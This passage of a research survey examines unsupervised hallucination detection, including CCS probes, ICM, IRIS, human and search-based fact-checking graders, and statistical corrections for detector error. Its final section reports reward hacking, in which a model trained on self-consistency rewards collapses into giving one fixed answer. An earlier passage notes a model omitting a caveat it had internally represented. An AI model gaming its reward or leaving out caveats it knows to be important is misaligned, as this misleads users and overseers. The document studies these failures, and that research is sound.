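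Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes factual truth from support by evidence. Factual truth lies outside the model, so in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. A checker can certify that supplied evidence supports an answer, but a supported answer can still be false.

### Contrast-consistent search

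One possible substitute for labels is the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method gives a model each yes-or-no question twice, such as "Are cats mammals?", once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records a hidden state each time. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.

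The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses truth labels. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

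Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on truth labels. Guessing would score about 50%. Many of the datasets contained questions about the sentiment of a review or the topic of a text, so the result is weak evidence about factual recall.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore found information that the model's answers no longer showed. The false content may not have caused the drop, though, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

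### Why a consistent feature need not be truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the CCS loss without detecting truth. For example, a probe could detect only whether a question mentions an animal, setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if it does and the reverse if it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, the lowest possible, and the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Li, Jiang and colleagues found a related problem in Gold's setting. If a learner sees only pairs in which one statement is true and the other false, without knowing which is which, a hypothesis and its opposite fit the pairs equally well.

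The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore tested this in practice on film reviews, using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. The two other methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many CCS probes did so perfectly.

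In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In another test, the prompt explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced these wrong answers, but the other two methods usually didn't.

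Burns argued that a model contains few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disagree, because representing what many groups believe may help a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs may be as logically consistent as the truth. A feature that tracks what most people believe is a particular concern for a factuality detector, because it could be logically consistent and still mark popular misconceptions as true.

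*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs of hidden states into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that a distracting feature like "Banana" no longer stands out. This corrects for differences between clusters but can't show that the most prominent remaining feature is truth.

### Searching for coherent labels

The strongest positive result comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a few random true-or-false labels, typically eight, and adds or revises labels one at a time. It looks for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalizes contradictions. For TruthfulQA, labelling two different answers to the same question as true counted as a contradiction. The researchers then fine-tuned the model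 on the labels it had produced.

The method matched the accuracy of training on the benchmark's own labels when used with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and did moderately worse with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues found the result suspiciously good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them replicated the result with separate code on another model.

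ICM was also tested on a task designed to make it fail, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing. The method can bring out a concept that already stands out in the model, but it can't identify which concept the user has in mind.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods under less favourable conditions, though it replaced ICM with a prompting method that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. When the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political claims from the LIAR dataset, the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct, but the answers from nearly all the methods matched the claims'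 political leaning more closely than their truth.

CCS did significantly worse when all its training examples were correct, so it may work less well as models improve and errors become rare. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no factual answer, as about maths solutions. Such a detector might give confident scores to claims that human graders would leave unsettled.

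### Using the model's stated confidence as a label

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, replace truth labels with the model's own assessment. Their method, IRIS, asks a model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true and records the hidden state at the end of that reasoning. A separate prompt asks for the probability that the statement is correct. A small neural network then learns to predict this probability from the hidden state. Because the stated probabilities contain mistakes, training blends each one with the network's current prediction:

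target = β × stated probability + (1 − β) × current prediction

When β is 0.8, a stated probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.5 give a target of 0.82. The network's prediction can therefore partly offset a label that doesn't fit the pattern in the other labels.

Srey and colleagues tested IRIS with Llama 3.1 8B on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, on human-labelled ChatGPT responses (HaluEval2), and on six models' continuations of Wikipedia articles (HELM). The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

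| Method | Truth labels in training | True and false statements | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | No | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Asking the model to reason and decide | No | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | No | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Yes | 89.7 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| IRIS's hidden states with truth labels | Yes | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

Truth labels added less than one percentage point on simple statements but 6 to 9 points on text written by language models, which is what a factuality grader has to judge. Part of the HaluEval2 score may also reflect lopsided data. IRIS and both supervised probes scored exactly 93.22% on its open-domain questions, as they would if all three gave every response the same verdict.

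IRIS does more than copy the stated probabilities. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it was about 12 points more accurate than a cut-off at a stated probability of 0.5. But if the model states a high probability that a misconception is true, the training label is wrong too, and blending that label with the network's own prediction helps only if the prediction is better.

The method also depends on how the user asks for the probability. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 points when Srey and colleagues added misleading hints to the reasoning prompt. But when they put similar hints in the probability prompt, the model output zero every time, which made the labels useless.

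*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also supports the concern about substitute labels. It reports that probes trained to predict semantic entropy failed to separate wrong answers from right ones, while probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. The link between entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA.

### Labels inside "unsupervised" methods

Methods that train without truth labels often still use some at another stage. CCS can separate statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both options against the test set's labels and reported the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and", but didn't use it for their main results.

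Choosing the probe's sign takes few labels. If a probe is right 71.2% of the time, a majority vote over eleven randomly chosen labelled questions would pick the correct sign about 93% of the time. But taking the higher of the two signs' accuracies would raise the average score of a probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions from 50% to 52%.

Researchers may also use labels to choose a layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS worked best on the original maths problems, and chose each unsupervised probe's sign by its AUROC. Both choices require knowing the correct answers, and the methods failed their tests even with this help. Srey and colleagues used the last layer for their main results, but found that the middle layer was better on average and that the best choice varied between datasets. They also report that β "requires careful tuning", and compared its settings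 by accuracy, which can't be calculated without labels.

A detector's threshold may include an assumption about the error rate. When Srey and colleagues compared IRIS with EigenScore, they flagged every statement whose uncertainty was above the median, which effectively assumes that half the statements are false. If only 10% were false, even a detector that ranked every false statement above every true one would have a precision of 20% at this threshold. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the correct answers.

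The choice of prompt raises the same problem. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that the unsupervised methods became more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. They knew which prompt was better only because the benchmark had an answer key. Without a key, a user could choose the worse prompt, or a probe that tracks political leaning, and see nothing wrong in the scores. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure, and detecting one requires at least some labelled answers from the same task.

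## How reliable are human graders, and graders that look up evidence?

A few labelled answers can show that a probe has learned the wrong thing, but only if the labels are right. Human error also limits how well any detector can score against human graders. If two graders disagree on 10% of yes-or-no claims, a detector must disagree with one of them on each of those claims, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%.

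### How often two people agree

How much human graders agree depends on the task and on who is grading. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check single facts in biographies against Wikipedia. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduate students check claims about research against the papers a model had cited. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked the actions and claims of AI agents that search the web and write long reports. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers whether summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides contained factual errors.

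| Graders | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | Facts in biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI | 96%, 90% and 88% |
| Postgraduates | Whether the cited paper exists and the citation is correct | 93.5% |
| Postgraduates | Whether the paper supports the claim | 92.5% |
| Annotators with master's degrees | Actions and claims of research agents | Kappa 0.83 |
| Crowdworkers | Whether an answer contains a factual error | AC1 0.64 |

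AC1 corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but is more reliable when nearly all the labels are the same. The crowdworkers' AC1 for whether an answer was a refusal was 0.94, so they could follow instructions, but checking facts takes more effort than spotting refusals.

Min and colleagues also published how common each label was, so their agreement percentages can be roughly converted to kappas of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Agreement between Valjakka and colleagues' annotators was in the same range, at 0.808. A detector that reached a kappa of about 0.8 with a careful grader would therefore agree with that grader about as well as a second careful grader would.

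High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, though. Niwa and colleagues' annotators took about nine minutes per claim, whereas the research-agent annotators went through about 8,800 items at 10 to 20 seconds each. Two people with similar training who work that fast could overlook the same errors and so agree.

### What human graders miss

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured graders' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they had to check. The graders were PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each proposed research questions in an area where they had published, and AI research agents wrote reports on those questions. The specialists then chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. Four in five of these tests contained an inserted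 error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier, and the rest were correct.

The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right, although rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. They mislabelled between 24% of the inserted errors, if they got every correct claim wrong, and 49%, if they got every correct claim right. They knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay, so carelessness probably isn't the main explanation. Verifying a single claim in such a report can take hours.

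The same specialists did much better as reviewers. When an AI verifier disagreed with an existing label, it submitted a verdict with evidence, and the specialist decided whether the verdict or the label was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. Some of that gain came from evidence the verifiers had found, and some may have come from rechecking the same claims.

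How assertively an answer is worded also affects human judgments. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then carefully labelled 300 examples themselves to compare with crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

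In another test, crowdworkers saw an answer to a different request and rated it as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have influenced their factuality ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels may also contain biases. Requiring graders to copy out the passage that decides their verdict, as Niwa and colleagues did, might reduce these effects because graders could rely less on tone.

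Commercial graders may have too little time for that. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* article about a rater who worked on Google's Gemini models. Her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Niwa and colleagues' annotators, at their pace, would get through fewer than two claims in 15 minutes.

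Even a grader who looks things up can be misled by a gap in the evidence. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI's biographies that their freelancers had marked as unsupported. Only 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, five were subjective, and one was irrelevant. In one case Wikipedia was wrong, and the remaining three were annotation errors. One biography, for example, stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This fact is in Wikipedia, but on the newspaper's page instead of Arbore's.

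A few human errors in a benchmark can account for much of an accurate model's recorded error rate. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of 3% for the original SimpleQA benchmark, on which GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%. If GPT-5 answered the faulty questions correctly but was marked wrong, those questions account for about three-fifths of its recorded errors.

### Looking up evidence automatically

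An evidence-based grader automates most of what a careful human does. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cited the SimpleQA paper for a claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. Their grader handles such a claim in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model splits the answer into claims that can be checked, and keeps the citation with each one.
2. **Search.** It writes search queries and retrieves sources, in this case the SimpleQA paper.
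3. **Compare.** It reads the relevant passages and finds that the paper requires answers that don't change over time.
4. **Label.** It records that the paper exists but doesn't support the claim, and marks the claim as a hallucination.

HalluHard's definition of hallucination is based on support from sources, so a true claim can also count as one if its citation is wrong.

Min and colleagues helped establish this approach in 2023. A model's FActScore is the share of facts in each answer that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the questions the model answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Human grading cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model check each fact against them. It estimated models' overall scores with an error of less than 2%, but mistakes on individual facts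 can cancel out in an overall score.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. For each fact, a language model writes up to five queries, using the earlier results to write the next one, and then decides whether the results support the fact.

### SAFE's "superhuman" result

SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters. On this basis, the DeepMind researchers wrote that language model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

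The 100 cases were a random subset, as Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports, so they allow an estimate for all the disagreements. SAFE and the crowdworkers disagreed on 28% of the facts. If SAFE was right in 76% of those cases, the crowdworkers were right in at most 24%. The difference in overall accuracy is therefore at least

0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) = 0.146

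or about 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on 76 out of 100 is about ±8 points, which puts the difference between roughly 10 and 19 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for SAFE's advantage over these crowdworkers.

The sample can't show how accurate SAFE is, because nobody rechecked the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed. Any false claim that both accepted would have been missed. The 76% also depends on the judgment of whoever settled the 100 disputes. If we take that person's verdicts as the truth, we are assuming that somebody can grade more reliably than either SAFE or the crowdworkers.

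The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and likened it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that a convincing test would need expert fact-checkers and more detail about how the human raters worked.

Later results support the objection. Fan and colleagues compared graders on more than 120 claims about research, and SAFE did worse than the postgraduates at judging whether a paper supported a claim. The automated graders' figures in the next table measure agreement with the two students' consensus.

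| Comparison | Citation is correct | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three graders matched the students' consensus on citations at least as often as the students matched each other. On the harder question of what the source says, they matched the consensus less often than the students matched each other. SAFE and HalluHard's grader differ by only about seven claims on that question, which is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

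*DeepFact* reports a larger gap, with its verifier 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on claims from research reports. However, AI verifiers had proposed changes to the benchmark's labels, so the labels could favour graders that reason similarly.

Automated graders also did well on general factual questions in one study. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had graders choose the better of two long factual answers. Giving a language model a fact-checking tool improved its agreement with the correct choices in every setup, and models with tools agreed with those choices more often than human annotators did. The prompt also mattered a lot. Without the tool, GPT-4o agreed with the correct choices 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 78% with a detailed one that could have it write its own answer first.

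### Why search results mislead a grader

SAFE sees only the short snippets in search results, not the full pages. It can therefore find a true claim unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE accepted the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations, after five searches returned much the same misleading snippets. A grader that made one search and examined the top five results carefully got the answer right.

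HalluHard's grader opens the sources instead. It searches for up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence. In each round it typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. If it still can't decide, it passes the claim to a model with its own web search. The search fees for more than 120 claims were about $0.11, plus the cost of running the language model, while the two postgraduates took around ten hours.

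### How benchmarks and AI companies grade facts now

Short-answer benchmarks usually avoid the search step. SimpleQA Verified gives an LLM judge an answer key. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has models answer questions on 41 topics from memory. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and a model neither gains nor loses points for declining to answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the public part of AA-Omniscience to measure factual hallucinations. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. It declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also lists SimpleQA Verified and ECLeKTic, a multilingual test based on Wikipedia articles that existed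 in only one language.

Published hallucination rates aren't always comparable, even when the grading is sound, because they can be calculated differently. *AA-Omniscience* reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. These add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) divides wrong answers by all questions, and reports a hallucination rate of 40% and an accuracy of 55% for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA. With AA-Omniscience's formula, that hallucination rate would be 89%.

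The four benchmarks in the FACTS suite cover questions about images, recall from memory, use of search, and answers based on a supplied document, so their average combines factual correctness with reference faithfulness. Kaggle, a data science platform, runs all the evaluations and keeps some prompts private, which Cheng and colleagues intend to guard against models that fit the test too closely.

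For long answers, OpenAI used graders that look up evidence. In one test, the o3 model listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each as true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Because o3 was also the grader, any bias towards its own answers should have made the gap look smaller.

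In another test, OpenAI used a grader with web access and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

This is one of the most relevant checks because it covers the kind of answers that users receive. But the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were false. It would mean a kappa of 0.50 if the grader and the people had each called half the claims true, but only 0.22 if each had called 80% true. OpenAI doesn't give those proportions, the number of disagreements it inspected, or the inspectors' qualifications. The check also doesn't cover false claims that the grader failed to extract.

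None of these benchmarks and system cards uses a reference-free detector to score factuality. Anthropic does examine its model's internals, but it does so to find differences between the model's internal states and its words. It took transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning and used a tool to translate the model's hidden states into ordinary language. Anthropic lists cases in which those states seemed to represent a caveat as important, but the response left it out. A factuality grader could pass such a response, because every claim in it might be true.

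### Errors that both kinds of grader share

An evidence-based grader fails when its search misses the right page or finds a wrong one. A reference-free detector fails when the model is confidently wrong. Often only one of them fails, but some claims are likely to mislead both:

| Claim | Evidence-based grader | Reference-free detector |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception the model always repeats, but good sources correct | Probably catches it | Probably misses it |
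| A true fact the model knows well, but search doesn't find | Probably raises a false alarm | Probably accepts it |
| An invented citation that changes with every sample | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| A falsehood common on the web and in the training data | May miss it | Probably misses it |
| A true fact rare on the web and in the training data | May raise a false alarm | May raise a false alarm |

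The last two rows have a common cause, since much of the models' training data comes from the same web that graders search. If a model repeats an outdated benefit rate, for example, a search could return several old pages that seem to confirm it. Restricting the search to current official pages, or using a list of approved domains as Niwa and colleagues did, would help the evidence-based grader but not the detector.

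Evidence-based graders also rely on language models to read what they find. *SAGE* (2025) found that judges without search often relied on what they had learned in training to confirm the answer they were grading. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, three judges agreed with a key-based judge on 51% to 83% of GPT-3.5's answers without search, and on 79% to 91% with it. On TriviaQA, the range rose only from 80–85% to 82–89%. If a search returns nothing useful, an evidence-based grader may also rely on what it learned in training and accept a familiar false claim.

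As with faulty answer keys, errors that a detector shares with the grader make the detector look more accurate than it is. If both accept a false claim that is stated confidently, the detector's verdict is counted as correct. To find such cases, people would have to recheck the claims that both accepted, as well as those they disagreed on.

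## Can detector scores compare models without human labels?

A benchmark usually publishes one number per model, and readers compare the numbers. Without human labels, it could run a detector on every model's answers and publish the share that the detector flags. That share depends on the detector's mistakes as well as the model's. Let e be the model's true error rate, r the detector's recall, and a its false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that it flags. Then

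flagged rate f = r·e + a·(1 − e)

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 15% | 12% |
| Detector's recall | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Detector's false-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Right answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 4.25% | 8.8% |
| Flagged rate | 8.75% | 18.4% |

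Model C is wrong more often than model D, but the detector flags less than half as many of C's answers. This could happen with a sampling-based detector if C repeats most of its errors across samples while D's errors vary.

If r and a were the same for both models, and r were larger than a, the flagged rate would rise linearly with the error rate and the ranking would be right. There is little reason to expect r and a to be the same across models when the detector is reference-free. Such detectors' recall can fall as models improve, and even the ranking of detectors can change from one model to another.

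### Correcting the flagged rate

Solving the formula for e gives the true error rate:

e = (f − a) / (r − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. The correction gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 15% for Model C and (0.184 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 12% for Model D, so the ranking is right again.

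But we have to measure r and a on answers that people have labelled, separately for each model. If we used Model D's values for Model C, C's estimated error rate would be −1.8%, and if we used C's values for D, D's would be 54%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge-invariance assumption" for the idea that one set of rates fits every model. This assumption is more plausible for an LLM judge, which reads only the text, than for a detector whose score comes from the samples or hidden states of the model under test.

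The correction also magnifies small errors when r and a are close. For Model C, r − a is 0.25, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of four points in the estimated error rate. For Model D, the same error becomes 1.4 points.

Conditions for correcting scores for grader error are better when one grader handles one kind of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. With those detection and false-flag rates, if the model flags 10% of pairs as similar, the estimated true share is 8.1%. The paper applied this correction to 65,704 pairs and states that it assumes both rates are constant across all of them.

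*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended products were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the two rates rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people had confirmed 23 defects. When f is zero, the formula can't return a positive error rate, however low the judge's recall.

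### SelfCheckGPT on the Hallucinations Leaderboard

The Hallucinations Leaderboard, a public comparison of open models hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face, used the detector SelfCheckGPT to score models on one of its tasks. According to the Hugging Face announcement, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, the task used the NLI variant on 238 prompts, with five extra passages per prompt instead of 20. The main passage counted as a hallucination if any of its sentences had a high probability of being inconsistent with the extra passages.

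Mistral 7B OpenOrca scored best on this task in the early results, partly because it always gave empty answers, which don't contradict each other. Another model scored well because its passages were very similar. The rule also penalises longer passages, since each extra sentence gives the detector another chance to flag the passage.

Empty answers contain no false claims, so that model's low hallucination count is technically correct. But the score gives no credit for answering, and it can't distinguish a model that answers correctly from one that repeats the same false claim. Hugging Face found the empty answers by reading the text. A benchmark could exclude them automatically, but excluding repeated false claims would require someone who knows they are false.

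The leaderboard's other tasks reduce its dependence on SelfCheckGPT. The accompanying paper, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), describes a factuality score that averages results from several tasks, such as answering trivia questions and judging whether claims are true. All the tasks listed under that score have answer keys or truth labels, and SelfCheckGPT isn't among them.

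### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled answers

Other researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy on new questions without labelling the answers. One common method, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled questions from elsewhere to set a threshold on the model's confidence. If the model is right on 80% of those questions and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 80% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence then exceeds 0.7 on 65% of the new questions, the method predicts 65% accuracy.

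A confidence threshold set on one set of questions can be used to estimate accuracy on another if confidence has the same relation to accuracy on both. Using that threshold on another model is risky. Post-training can make confident errors much more common, so a threshold set on a base model could make its post-trained version look far too accurate.

In practice, "label-free" often means only that nobody has labelled the new questions, and the method may still rely on labelled data from elsewhere. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023) notes that some methods in this field need labelled data from several other domains. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (2024) uses a confidence threshold as one baseline and the average accuracy on labelled tasks as another.

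A second approach uses disagreement between models. *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023) estimated the accuracy of models on industrial language tasks from disagreement within an ensemble, with an average error as low as 0.4%. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) compared a language model's annotations with those of a smaller "student" model. A measure based on their agreement correlated strongly with annotation accuracy and could identify the best language model. Such a correlation helps rank models but doesn't give an error rate.

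It may seem impossible to learn error rates from disagreement alone, but three models are enough under strict conditions. Suppose they judge the same claims as true or false, they err independently, and each is equally likely to err on true and false claims. If models i and j have error rates eᵢ and eⱼ and agree on a share Aᵢⱼ of the claims, then

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

Three pairs of models give three equations for three unknown error rates. If the first and second models agree on 74% of the claims, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first model, 1 − 2e₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so its error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for the second and 30% for the third, assuming all three models do better than chance.

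The idea of estimating error rates without knowing the true answers dates back to at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene did this for several observers. Recent work such as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) cites their paper.

The calculation fails when models share errors. Suppose all three models also accept the same misconceptions, which make up a tenth of the claims, and behave as before on the rest. The first model's true error rate is now 19%, but the formula gives 9.6% because the models agree on every misconception. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) notes that high agreement on a task in its own results could mean either that the task was easy or that the models were "all wrong in the same direction". Tests by Gorbett and colleagues showed that language models share many errors, so independence is a poor assumption for facts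 that models learn from the same web pages.

### Training a model to agree with itself

These problems arise even if nobody tunes a model to the benchmark. If a benchmark rewards consistency, a developer can also improve a model's score by training it to give the same answer each time it is asked a question. Suppose this training leaves Model C's error rate at 15% but makes its answers more uniform, so the detector's recall drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and its false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.02. The flagged rate then falls from 8.75% to 3.95%, although the model is wrong just as often.

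Researchers have done this kind of training on purpose, because agreement is easier to get than answer keys. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each maths problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

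At first this worked well. With each of three training sets, the model's accuracy on other competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the sets, that peak about equalled the peak from training with correct answers. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, the model reached 75% of that method's final performance.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is ideal under a reward for self-consistency, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The collapsed model would have received an excellent score on a consistency benchmark.

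*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence. How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, whose next token is easy to predict. The decline was slower with majority voting, but the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

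He and colleagues also explain why such training tends to strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers. If p is the probability of the majority answer before an update, then the most that an update can raise it to is

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% could rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In a test that rewarded confidence, the researchers trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 maths problems. Training changed whether its most probable answer was correct on only three. On the other 22 it made the model more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong.

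*EMPO*, the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), likewise trains the model to lower its semantic entropy. Each answer's reward is the share of samples in its group. In the earlier example about Annie Jump Cannon, the answers 200, 180 and 300 would earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If 180 had been the most common answer, it would have earned the highest reward despite being wrong. A benchmark that used semantic entropy to score a model trained this way would measure what the training had optimised.

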